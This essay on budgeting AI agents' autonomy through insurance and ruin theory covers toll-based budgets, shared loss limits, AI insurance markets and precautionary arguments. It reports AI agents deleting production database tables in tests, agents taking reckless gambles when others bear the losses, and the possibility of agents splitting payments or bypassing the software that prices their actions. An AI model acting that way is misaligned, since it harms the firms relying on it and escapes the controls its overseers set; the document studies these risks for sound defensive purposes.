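The agent never holds the credentials for the database or payment system. This would have blocked the route to the PocketOS deletion, provided no file contained a usable token. In the tested version, reading, adding data and making small payments don't draw on the budget. Changes to existing data become previews when the budget is too low, deletions become log entries, large payments become drafts, and commitments to outsiders go to a person.

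Because small payments are free, splitting a large payment into small ones would avoid the charge, so the contract must count split actions together. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing this for all actions under the same operator's control.

### What the budget guarantees

The theoretical paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true tolls of all actions that go ahead add up to no more than the starting budget, B₀. The software never approves an action whose estimated toll exceeds the remaining budget, so the estimates for these actions add up to at most B₀. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls also add up to at most B₀.

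The hard part is the assumption that, with probability 1 − δ, none of the estimates is too low. Chen suggests conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from the size of past errors. Its standard form requires past and future cases to be interchangeable. An agent that changes its behaviour when the software refuses a request breaks that condition, and Chen notes that the method then needs an adaptive version. A new model could also break the condition.

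The guarantee limits tolls, which are prices for risk, but the action with a $16 toll can still cost $100,000. Chen states that the theorem does not show that tolls improve outcomes overall.

Chen's experimental paper uses a stronger condition that does cover losses. Each action has its own reserve, and the chance that its loss exceeds that reserve must be no more than a small allowance. If the allowances add up to α (here the total permitted chance of failure, not the tail index), the chance that any loss exceeds its reserve is at most α. Total losses therefore stay within total reserves with probability at least 1 − α.

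That resembles a probability of ruin, but it can be far stricter. In the running example, with exponential losses, no new contributions and a 1% tolerance, the $500,000 covers only 122 tasks if the firm divides the tolerance equally between them. The firm sets aside nearly $4,000 for each task, though the expected loss is $2. Calculating the distribution of total losses directly gave about 117,000 tasks for the same reserve and tolerance.

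The thousandfold difference arises because the guarantee requires each task's reserve to cover that task's loss. In ruin theory, the whole $500,000 can cover losses from whichever tasks go wrong. Chen's software also does not restore a deducted reserve when the action turns out well, and only records the unused amount for later analysis. This may suit a session with a few dangerous actions, but it is a poor way to budget a year of small ones.

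Tolls can still produce a true ruin budget if the firm spends only part of its reserve on them. With the exponential ρ, each action multiplies the expected danger score by at most e^(γ × toll). If total tolls never exceed B₀, the martingale argument used for Lundberg's inequality gives

probability of ruin ≤ e^(−γ(u − B₀))

For exponential losses, the best choice of γ is about 0.0000215 per dollar. This sets the toll at $3.50 per task, and a 1% tolerance lets the firm spend about $285,000 of its $500,000 on tolls. That covers 81,500 tasks, the same number that the time-dependent Lundberg inequality allowed. The two methods agree because they rest on the same argument, but the toll method, like the earlier charges for each role, still works if the mix of tasks changes.

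### The experiments

The table gives the budget that released half of the agents' "authority" in each of Chen's four settings. Authority is a count of the requested actions, weighted in most settings toward larger payments and outside commitments.

| Setting | Material | Budget needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with 5 cases | 289 units |
| Retail service | 30 recorded runs from a public benchmark | 576 units |
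| Airline service | 30 recorded runs from the same benchmark | 1,014 units |
| Database changes | 360 replayed trajectories | 6,457 units |

The order makes sense, because a shop can usually correct a mistaken refund, while a deleted database table may be impossible to recover. But Chen chose the loss values and the weights, so a firm can't use the paper's table to decide how much money to hold. The paper's text also puts the database figure above 8,000, but the software had released up to 55% of the authority by then, which fits 6,457 better.

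In the database test, three models each proposed 30 sequences of actions in each of four scenarios. Chen replayed the same 360 sequences with different budgets, so any change in the result came from the budget, not from differences in the models' behaviour. At budgets up to 6,250, no destructive action ran and the mean loss was at most $227. At 6,500, destructive actions ran in 53.3% of the sequences and the mean loss rose to $947.

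Deleting a table required about 6,400 units of budget, so a budget just below that blocked every deletion, and one just above it let an agent make one. The assigned loss from a mistaken deletion was only $1,350, so the required budget was nearly five times the damage it was meant to cover. Similarly, raising the budget for airline bookings from 500 to 750 allowed the first bookings and multiplied the estimated loss by 14. A small increase in an agent's budget may therefore suddenly allow its most dangerous action.

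The refund simulator gives the best evidence that pricing can do better than a flat limit. It counted wrongly refused refunds as losses, so blocking everything also led to losses. A flat limit on each action released 75% of the authority with a mean loss of $287, while the priced version, with a budget of 700, released 77% with a loss of $147. However, the simulator covered only five cases, and the same author set both the prices and the losses.

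Chen also ran three live models on two database tasks, repeating each combination five times. At a budget of 500, the software prevented the expected loss in all 30 runs. At 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in every run of the deletion task, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. After a first refusal, the models averaged between 1 and 2.4 further priced requests, and the model that made the most on one task made the fewest on the other.

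All three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) are weaker than those available in December 2026, and the benchmark recordings came from the older GPT-4o. A more capable agent might bypass the software that prices its requests, and the experiments did not test this possibility. They do show that the accounting works when every action passes through that software.

### One limit for all the agents

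Several agents can share a budget in Chen's design, but each database trajectory in the tests had its own. A firm with many agents can stay within every separate limit and still lose more in total than it can afford.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. On ordinary days the agents stayed within this tolerance. Then a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once. Every order was within its limit, but the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With 1,000 agents, losses were 48 times the tolerated amount.

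A shared running balance kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. Before each order, the software deducted a cautious estimate of the order's unrecoverable loss, and it refused the order if the balance was too low. The deduction had to happen before the order went out. A circuit breaker that stopped the agents after detecting losses let those losses reach 2.2 times the tolerance when the information arrived late.

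The drawback of this safety was that only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through. Once the balance was gone, routine orders also had to wait for the next period. A firm would probably want to keep part of the balance for essential work.

The same reasoning applies to M. Suppose each of ten agents can lose at most $20,000, but a single bad update can affect all ten. The relevant cap is then $200,000, which reduces the budget from 45,500 tasks a year to 17,300. Enforcing a $50,000 limit on their combined losses from one fault would raise the budget to 39,400.

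A shared balance still depends on correct prices. When the simulated software charged half of the proper amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Overcharging only made it refuse more orders, so such errors are easier to notice and correct. Correlated losses caused more trouble. In one test, the price alert also reduced the share of each order's value that the company could recover from 75% to 25%. The software kept charging its usual prices, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the balance still looked safe. Switching to crisis prices after the alert began helped only if the software detected the alert almost immediately. For its limit to hold in such a crisis, a firm has to charge crisis prices beforehand, which means its agents will do less on normal days.

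## How far does the insurance analogy hold?

The analogy holds well for the arithmetic of reserves and losses, but less well for how insurers and firms control them. A firm cannot spread losses over thousands of policyholders as an insurer can. But it can stop its agents within minutes, while an insurer usually has to honour a policy until it expires.

| Feature | Insurer | Firm with agents | Better placed |
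|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of losses | Many policyholders, partly independent | One portfolio, often on one model | Insurer |
| Loss experience | Claims from many clients | A few incidents a year | Insurer |
| Knowledge of each risk | Questionnaires and audits | Full logs of what its agents did | Firm |
| Refusing a risk | Declines the applicant | Gives the task to a person | Either |
| Income | Premiums, usually in advance | Savings that arrive only while agents work | Insurer |
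| Capital | Regulators set a minimum | Managers can spend it | Insurer |
| Response to bad news | Often waits for renewal | Stops or redesigns the agents | Firm |

### What pooling is worth

Suppose 100 firms like the one with a $500,000 reserve pool their reserves and contributions in one fund that pays for all their incidents. If the losses are independent and exponential, each firm can run 49,900 tasks a year instead of 40,800 while the fund's chance of ruin stays at 1%. If the losses follow a power law with α = 1.5, each firm's budget rises from 3,300 tasks to about 20,700. A $2 million incident would ruin any of these firms alone, but it costs the fund only 4% of its reserve. A large company could get some of this benefit by having its departments share a reserve.

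Pooling stops helping if the tail of losses is heavy enough because, as Trout and colleagues point out, each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium to absorb it. Pooling also does little about a fault that hits every member at once. Xu and colleagues prove that if a shared failure would cost more per customer than the insurer holds per customer, the chance of ruin in a very large pool is at least the chance of that failure. A firm whose agents all run on one model is exposed to this kind of shared failure from the start.

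Insurers also face adverse selection, which occurs when a price attracts high-risk customers and drives away low-risk ones. In Xu and colleagues' simulated market, low-risk customers leave when everyone pays the same premium, and the premium then climbs towards the cost of covering the riskiest customers.

The same thing can happen inside a firm. The charges worked out earlier were 5.2 cents for a drafting task and $92.68 for a database migration. If 1% of tasks are migrations, a flat charge would have to be about 98 cents a task to raise the same money. Departments that draft documents would pay about 19 times their own charge and might switch to agents the firm hasn't approved, while migrations would look almost free. This is another reason to set a separate charge for each role.

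An insurer sees far more claims than any one firm has incidents, but it knows less about each client than the client does. Trout and colleagues say that applicants often answer underwriting questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or deliberately. A firm can read its own agents' logs if it keeps them.

### The right to stop

The firm's best advantage over an insurer is that it can stop running its agents. Suppose it runs 40,000 tasks a year, has exponential losses, and will shut its agents down for good if its surplus ever falls below $250,000. It is then ruined only if a single incident takes its surplus from at least $250,000 to below zero. The chance of this is about one in 4 million, compared with 0.54% for a firm that keeps its agents running. However, the firm also has a 6.6% chance of shutting its agents down and losing their work.

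With heavy tails, the same rule barely reduces the chance of ruin. At 3,300 tasks a year and α = 1.5, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.99%, because the first incident to cross the line usually goes past zero as well.

The right to stop the agents is also less useful if nobody can take over their work. A firm that has dismissed the people who used to do that work may keep its agents running through a bad period because the alternative is to close.

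Redesign helps with both kinds of tail. At 60,000 tasks a year, the firm's expected losses are $120,000 against contributions of $100,000, so ruin is eventually certain. If the firm repairs the cause of each incident, and each repair removes a tenth of the remaining risk, expected losses fall below contributions after two incidents. An insurer can demand repairs at renewal, but the firm can make them on the afternoon of the incident. A new model may bring new faults, so the improvement may not last.

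### Income and capital

An insurer normally collects its premium before it bears the risk, but a firm that funds its reserve from the savings its agents produce gets the money only as they work. If the firm pauses the agents after a bad month, incidents and contributions both stop, so the reserve doesn't change. The pause gives the firm time to find the fault, but it doesn't affect the lifetime probability of ruin, which depends on the ratio of incidents to contributions.

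Savings can also disappear at the same time as damage appears. If an agent has been corrupting records for a week, the firm has to pay for the damage and redo the week's work, so the savings it booked for those tasks never existed. Ruin theory treats premium income as certain, so a firm should be cautious about counting savings before it has checked the work.

Regulators also make insurers hold capital. European Union rules, for example, require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. But usually nobody outside the firm using AI agents checks that its $500,000 reserve is still there, and a manager who needs money for something else may treat it as spare. If someone can spend the reserve unnoticed, the firm can't rely on it as its starting capital, u. To prevent this, the firm could keep the money in a separate account and require the finance director's consent for withdrawals.

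### Should an agent know what remains of its budget?

An AI agent may behave differently if it can see its budget running out, whereas a house does not become more likely to burn down because its insurer is short of money. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked out when a shrinking budget makes an agent cautious and when it makes the agent reckless.

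In their model, each action produces a reward or a loss, which changes the agent's budget. The run ends when the budget reaches zero or the agent has used all its rounds. The agent tries to maximize its expected total, but it can't lose more than it has. An outcome worth R therefore changes a budget of b by

max(−b, R)

This is limited liability. Someone else, such as the firm that deployed the agent, bears the rest of the loss.

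Their worked example is an assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill, measured in points. It can choose between three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Possible outcomes | True expected value | Value to an agent with 10 points and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

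The moderate answer is best for the user. But an agent with only 10 points left ignores 90 of the 100 points it might lose, so it prefers the extreme answer.

A low balance can make an agent reckless near the end of a long run but timid when many rounds are left. Early on, the agent would lose all its future rewards if its balance reached zero, so it asks for more detail and builds up its balance slowly. Once the balance is large enough, the agent chooses the moderate answer, as the user would want.

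A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty for the worst outcome were a million points instead of 100, an agent with 10 points would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewarding a safe alternative can work if that alternative shares no possible outcome with the dangerous action. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for the neutral outcome would make asking for more detail the best choice. Without such an alternative, they can offer no guarantee.

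Five language models also played a gambling game. Each started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a golden coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game stopped if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, all three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the golden coin first. This was the better choice, with an expected final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds to play, they chose silver. They also chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning always chose silver.

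This is weak evidence of how agents behave at work. The prompt told each model to maximize its expected returns in a game that ended at zero, so the gamble was the right answer. The test shows that these 2025 models could find the strategy, not that an agent would push losses onto its employer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as a qualitative illustration. Their theory also assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities.

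Even so, a firm has little reason to tell an agent that it has $200 left and that the session ends when the money is gone. It is safer to keep the balance in the software that controls the agent, and to pass the work to a person when the balance runs out. The software can also refuse any action whose possible loss exceeds the balance. If no loss can exceed the balance b, then max(−b, R) equals R, so the agent bears its losses in full and has no extra incentive to gamble. It may still be too cautious, but that costs the firm less than gambling would.

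Hiding the remaining budget from an agent has a drawback, because an agent told that it had enough left for only one more risky action might save it for the most useful one. An agent could also infer from repeated refusals that little is left. Showing the agent how much of the budget each action would use, but not how much remains, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Staff can gamble with the reserve too

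Managers can have limited liability as well. Suppose a department has $50,000 left in its annual fund for agent errors, and a proposed project has a 90% chance of saving $60,000 and a 10% chance of costing $1 million. The firm should reject the project because its expected loss is $46,000. But if the department keeps the savings and loses only what is left in its fund, its expected gain is $49,000. The department has an even stronger incentive to approve the project in December if unspent money expires in January.

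People take more risk when someone else pays for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. Xu and colleagues write that in the insurance market, insured customers may use agents for higher-stakes work and providers may spend less on safety. Inside a firm, the most common version is probably that staff check the agents' work less often because they know a fund exists. In the earlier example of repeated errors, taking two days instead of one to notice a fault cut the budget from 15,600 tasks to 3,200, so a little inattention can use up most of the safety margin.

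Insurers respond by making the customer bear part of each loss. A firm can do the same with its departments, but it has to share gains and losses in equal proportion. A department that keeps all the savings and pays 10% of the losses would still want the project above. If its share of both is 10%, it ranks projects as the firm does. The share should also be small enough that people still report incidents, since a firm that punishes every mistake will not learn its true incident rate.

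### Buying cover for the largest losses

A firm that cannot cap its losses may be able to insure against the largest ones. Under excess-of-loss cover, the firm pays each loss up to a fixed amount, the retention, and the insurer pays the rest. If the retention is $100,000, a $700,000 incident costs the firm $100,000. The retention caps the firm's share of each loss, so R exists again.

The premium comes out of the firm's contributions. Let π be the amount the insurer expects to pay per incident, and suppose it charges k times that. The budget formula becomes

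λ ≤ c/((m(r) − 1)/r + kπ)

where m(r) now refers only to the part of each loss that the firm keeps. With a $100,000 retention, π is $135 for exponential losses and $6,030 for power-law losses with α = 1.5. At a 1% tolerance, the budgets in tasks per year are:

| Premium | Exponential losses | Power-law losses, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | 40,800 | 3,300 |
| Equal to the insurer's expected payments | 41,300 | 42,000 |
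| 2 times expected payments | 41,000 | 33,500 |
| 4 times | 40,600 | 23,900 |
| 10 times | 39,300 | 12,800 |

A firm with exponential losses gains almost nothing from insurance, but a firm with power-law losses can nearly quadruple its autonomy budget, even when the cover is priced at ten times its expected cost. Buying such a policy may still be right even though the firm loses heavily on it on average.

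The form of the cover matters. A policy that pays 30% of every loss has the same expected cost as the excess-of-loss policy, but it leaves the firm with a heavy tail of losses. Priced at twice the expected payments, it supports only about 5,300 tasks a year, compared with 33,500 for excess-of-loss cover.

Real policies also have an upper limit, and the firm bears any losses above it. With α = 1.5 and a premium of twice the expected payments, a limit of $50 million per incident lowers the budget from 33,500 tasks to about 18,600, and a limit of $5 million lowers it to 9,100. About one incident in 11,500 would exceed the $5 million limit, but those incidents account for most of the remaining risk. If the firm has good reason to think no incident could cost more than $5 million, it can ignore these reductions.

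All of these figures assume that the insurer pays promptly. If a valid claim takes nine months to settle, the firm may run out of cash before the payment arrives.

### What can a firm buy in late 2026?

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of the market. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents available in May 2026. The 26 consist of 14 products that explicitly cover AI, six older types of policy such as cyber and professional liability, and six sets of exclusions. Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no clear public position. The other 461 divided as follows:

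| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer says it covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| The policy neither names nor excludes it ("silent" cover) | 127 | 27.5% |
| The policy excludes it | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if marketing material named it, and they call the resulting 52.7% an upper bound. It doesn't measure the chance that a claim succeeds, and it counts products regardless of how much money backs them. The broadest product was the liability policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publicly claimed that the policy covered 44 of the 55 threats. Munich Re claimed that its performance guarantee covered 12. No product explicitly covered "shadow AI", which means staff using AI tools without approval.

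Leung and colleagues judge whether insurers can cover a risk by six criteria:

1. Losses occur at random.
2. Insurers can estimate how likely and how large they are.
3. Losses are independent of each other.
4. There is a limit to the largest possible loss.
5. Buyers and insurers can agree on a premium.
6. Losses are not intentional, and cover does not encourage carelessness.

Several of these criteria are also conditions in ruin theory. The second requires estimates of λ and the loss distribution, the third is the independence assumption, and the fourth is a loss cap. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucinations and gradual decline in a model's performance meet all six criteria. That seems generous for the second, since they also note that none of the AI products has a published claims history. They find that failure of a widely used model does not meet the third, fourth or fifth.

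The available cover also seems poorly matched to the incidents that occur. A companion paper, which Leung and colleagues summarize, compared insurance products with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered declining model performance, which caused none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

According to Trout and colleagues, standalone AI policies still offer only up to $50 million, which is plenty for the firm with $500,000 but one or two orders of magnitude less than the largest deployments will need. They describe the policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. To protect insurers from simultaneous claims, they recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. This exclusion is especially risky for a small firm, which could be covered for isolated errors but not for the shared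 fault most likely to ruin it. After an incident, the firm might also need detailed logs to prove that its own configuration, not the model, was to blame.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is still in policies that don't mention AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies to decide whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

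Other insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, standard wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusion forms.

The trend continued through the autumn. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies, often without customers checking. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the coverage gap, but the approved exclusions are consistent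 with her claim. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording.

New sellers are starting to cover AI risks that insurers exclude. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A seller that both controls the agents and pays for their errors has a good reason to make the controls work. But a young company may have thin reserves, and a fault in its monitoring software could affect all its customers at once, so a buyer should ask who ultimately backs the policy.

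For now, a firm should count insurance cover towards its autonomy budget only if the policy expressly covers errors by the firm's own AI agents. It should also check the definition at every renewal.

### Does better pricing prevent losses?

Xu and colleagues tested how an insurer could use an agent's execution trace, the record of each action in a run. Their software scores every action on factors such as how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. It then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate the expected claim.

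In one example, an agent repairs a date parser and then runs a migration on a production database. Six of its ten actions only read files and add no risk. The migration raises the estimated chance of a loss from 5.9% to 22.6%, and a final check lowers it to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The proposed premium is $12,324, nearly half of which covers the risk of an unusually bad result.

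The main pricing test used simulated portfolios with 25,000 episodes in total. A flat price for each product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 an episode. Pricing by trace reduced the error to $569 but did not change the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes. A more accurate premium changes who pays for a deletion but does not recover the data.

Losses fell only when someone stepped in before the dangerous action. Xu and colleagues applied different review rules to 1,000 real traces of coding agents:

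| Review rule | Episodes reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Review whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review on the advice of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cut the tail measure by 72%, which implies the measure was about $11,000 without review. The rule matched the AI panel with little more than a third as many reviews.

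Accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent either. Xu and colleagues counted a simulated insurer as solvent if its premiums for one period covered that period's claims and administrative costs. Adding a charge equal to 30% of the tail measure raised the share of solvent portfolios from 1.7% to 23.8%. A charge equal to the full tail measure raised the share from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The test is harsh because the insurer has no capital (u = 0 in ruin theory).

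The low starting figures come from a rival pricing method. *Quantifying trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a settlement standard for AI agents, and Xu and colleagues' comparison premium appears to follow it. That premium includes a discount for collateral and comes to about $3,732 for the database migration. This is well below the expected loss, so an insurer relying on premiums alone would eventually be ruined. However, the solvency test counted no outside capital, so the comparison may be unfair to a scheme in which collateral pays for part of the losses.

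All of the dollar losses in these tests came from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, using 31 public incidents to help set the scale. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports how they applied the rules but not the size of the losses.

The rules also make the pricing result look better than it would be in practice. In the simulation, the same hidden failure probability generated both the trace and the expected loss, so the trace was bound to be informative. The estimated risk ranking of episodes had a correlation of 0.948 with the true ranking. The signal was much weaker on 5,000 real coding traces, where the score would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 72% reduction came from real traces, but the same kind of rules supplied the losses and helped choose which runs to review.

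The rule for choosing what to review is still useful to a firm without insurance. In the running example, an average task has an expected loss of only $2, so it isn't worth paying $80 to review every task. But if all of that risk comes from one task in 100, each of those tasks has an expected loss of $200, and an $80 review that reliably catches the error is worth paying for. At 40,000 tasks a year, reviewing those 400 tasks would cost $32,000 and prevent $80,000 of expected losses. Reviewing 18.8% of all tasks, the rate in the experiment, would cost about $600,000.

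## Is the probability of ruin the right quantity to limit?

The probability of ruin is a sensible quantity to limit, because a ruined firm cannot earn back its losses later. But it should not be the only limit, because it doesn't account for how far losses exceed the reserve, how much harm falls on other people, or the value of the work that a tighter budget prevents.

### A good average can hide near-certain ruin

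Suppose a firm can stake its whole $500,000 reserve once a year on a project that has a 95% chance of increasing it by 20% and a 5% chance of losing all of it. The expected return is 14% a year. If 100 firms each take this bet once, about 95 of them gain a total of $9.5 million, and the other five or so lose a total of $2.5 million.

A firm that takes the bet every year for 50 years has an expected balance of about $350 million but a 92% chance of ending with nothing. The average is high only because the firm has an 8% chance of ending with about $4.6 billion. A firm that stakes half its balance each year halves its expected annual return to 7%, but it never reaches zero, and its median balance after 50 years is about $12 million.

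An expected value averages over all the firms that might take the bet, but each firm gets only one sequence of results. Limiting the probability of ruin stops a firm from relying on an average return when it will probably be ruined before earning it.

### Is any risk of ruin too much?

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) goes further and argues that society should refuse any genuine risk of total ruin, whatever the benefits. If a one-in-10,000 risk is reasonable to take once, it is reasonable to take again, and after 10,000 independent repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%. The paper also measures harm by how long it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Cost-benefit analysis then no longer works, because an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite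 benefit.

They apply this only to irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread uncontrollably, but leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an accident would be local. One company's bankruptcy is also local, so by their account the firm with $500,000 may weigh its risk of ruin against what its agents save.

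Repeating a risk makes ruin certain in the long run only if the risk at each repetition doesn't shrink too quickly, a condition that the general statement of the argument leaves out. With exponentially distributed losses and 25,000 tasks a year, the firm's surplus grows by $50,000 a year on average, so the yearly risk keeps falling and the chance of ruin over all future years is one in 540,000.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes a different problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is then as bad as a 50% chance, so the rule cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, but somebody then has to set a tolerance by deciding where "practically zero" begins.

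Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution forbids every option, because every option carries risk, including doing nothing. A firm that takes work away from its agents gives it to people, who also delete databases and send duplicate payments. If both choices carry some chance of ruin, a rule that forbids any chance of ruin gives no guidance.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They compare the paralysis objection to calling precaution inconsistent with crossing a road, where one pedestrian's mistake doesn't spread to everyone else. This answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for a choice between two options that both threaten the whole system. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends a milder reading that makes firms prove safety before harm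 occurs, without demanding zero risk or ignoring trade-offs. The statistician Andrew Gelman is wary of arguments that rest on the burden of proof, because they can leave out one side of a bet. But Gelman (2015) agrees that risks which hit everyone together deserve different treatment from individual risks.

Another objection is that a sharp line between ruin and everything else can make a small difference in harm outweigh any benefit. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) examines a rule that ranks options by their probability of catastrophe and considers other benefits only to break ties. Suppose a government defines catastrophe as a certain number of intensive-care patients. If its experts expect that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most one patient fewer than that number, the government may weigh those patients against the economic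 gain. If its least trustworthy adviser says the full number is possible, no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the possible harm has grown by only one patient. If the government makes the threshold vague instead, the rule can produce circular choices or forbid every option.

A firm with a $500,000 reserve that gave avoiding ruin absolute priority would draw the same sharp line. It could accept some risk of losing $499,999 for a large enough benefit, but no benefit could justify adding to the risk of losing $500,001. A 1% tolerance is more moderate because it lets the firm pursue other goals while the risk stays below 1%, but it still forbids a deployment with a 1.01% chance of ruin, whatever the benefits. Stefánsson accepts that some thresholds, such as extinction, may mark a real difference in kind. Insolvency is partly like that, since creditors can then take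 control of the company, but an internal loss limit is mostly arbitrary.

### The size of the shortfall and the value of the work

Two firms can have the same probability of ruin and leave very different debts. Over a period without contributions, a $500,000 reserve and a 1% tolerance allowed about 117,000 tasks for exponential losses and 36,400 for power-law losses with α = 1.5. In the event of ruin, losses exceed the reserve by an average of $20,000 for the firm with exponential losses and about $1 million for the firm with power-law losses.

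The tolerance also doesn't account for what the firm gives up to meet it. Suppose each unattended task saves $30 of staff time, or $28 after its expected $2 loss. With α = 1.5, cutting the work from 40,000 tasks a year to 3,300 reduces the lifetime probability of ruin from at least 36% to 1%, but forgoes about $1 million of net savings every year, twice the $500,000 reserve that the cut protects. The cut may still be right if the firm cannot survive losing $500,000, but if that figure is only an internal limit, the firm would do better to put some of those savings into the reserve and allow more work.

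### Harm the firm cannot pay for

A firm that owns $500,000 in total loses $500,000 whether its agent does $1 million or $1 billion of harm to other people. The legal scholar Steven Shavell calls such a firm judgment proof, meaning that it cannot pay everything a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Shavell shows that such parties take on too much risky activity and spend too little on making it safe.

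A firm can spend far less on controls than would be best for society. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and every $10,000 a year spent on controls divides that chance by e, or about 2.7. For society, more controls are worthwhile until an extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. That happens at about $69,000 a year, when the annual chance of harm has fallen to one in 100,000. But the firm itself would lose only $500,000, so its expected loss without controls is $5,000 a year. The first $10,000 of controls would save it about $3,200, so a firm that maximizes expected profit buys none.

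Limiting the probability of ruin doesn't correct this. A firm that tolerates a 1% probability of ruin over the coming year could run this agent with no controls, and the calculation would be the same if the possible harm were $1 million.

A negligence rule helps a little. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, so it can avoid liability by spending enough on controls. In this example, a firm would choose the full $69,000 of controls once it owned about $368 million under a negligence rule, compared with $1 billion under strict liability. A firm with $500,000 would spend nothing under either rule.

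Shavell considers several remedies. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premium, and works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. A minimum level of assets puts more of the firm's money at stake, but it also shuts out firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell finds the same drawbacks in a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Safety regulation can require particular precautions directly, but a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky work.

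Deaths need their own rule, because compensation cannot restore a life. If a budget counts a death only as the sum a court would award, a firm with a large enough reserve could treat a fatal error as acceptable. Whatever the size of its reserve, a firm should list actions that agents may never take unattended, such as changing a patient's drug dose or switching off an industrial safety system. Sunstein's point about risks on all sides applies to this ban too, since people also make dosing errors. An agent can still propose a change for a person to approve, which may preserve some of the benefit of using the agent.

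When the possible harm extends across society, a firm's own list is not enough, and rules must also come from outside the firm. The firm gains from the risk and bears little of the worst loss, so it has a reason to keep its list short, and a careless competitor may have no list. Even insurers do not expect ordinary policies to cover these cases. Trout and colleagues say that harm from AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI would require special liability laws, dedicated insurance institutions and government backstops. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a recession and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Liability and insurance schemes can pay for some of the damage, but preventing it depends on limits that apply before anyone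 deploys the agent.

### Two deployments, ranked six ways

Other measures of risk respond to the size of a shortfall. Suppose the firm with a $500,000 reserve has to choose between two deployments for a year:

- Deployment A saves $200,000 and has a 2% chance of causing a $600,000 loss.
- Deployment B saves $300,000 and has a 0.4% chance of causing a $20 million loss.

The firm spends the savings elsewhere, so they don't add to the reserve, and the reserve is all it can pay.

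| Measure | A | B | Better deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ruin | 2% | 0.4% | B |
| Value at risk, 99% | $600,000 | $0 | B |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $600,000 | $8 million | A |
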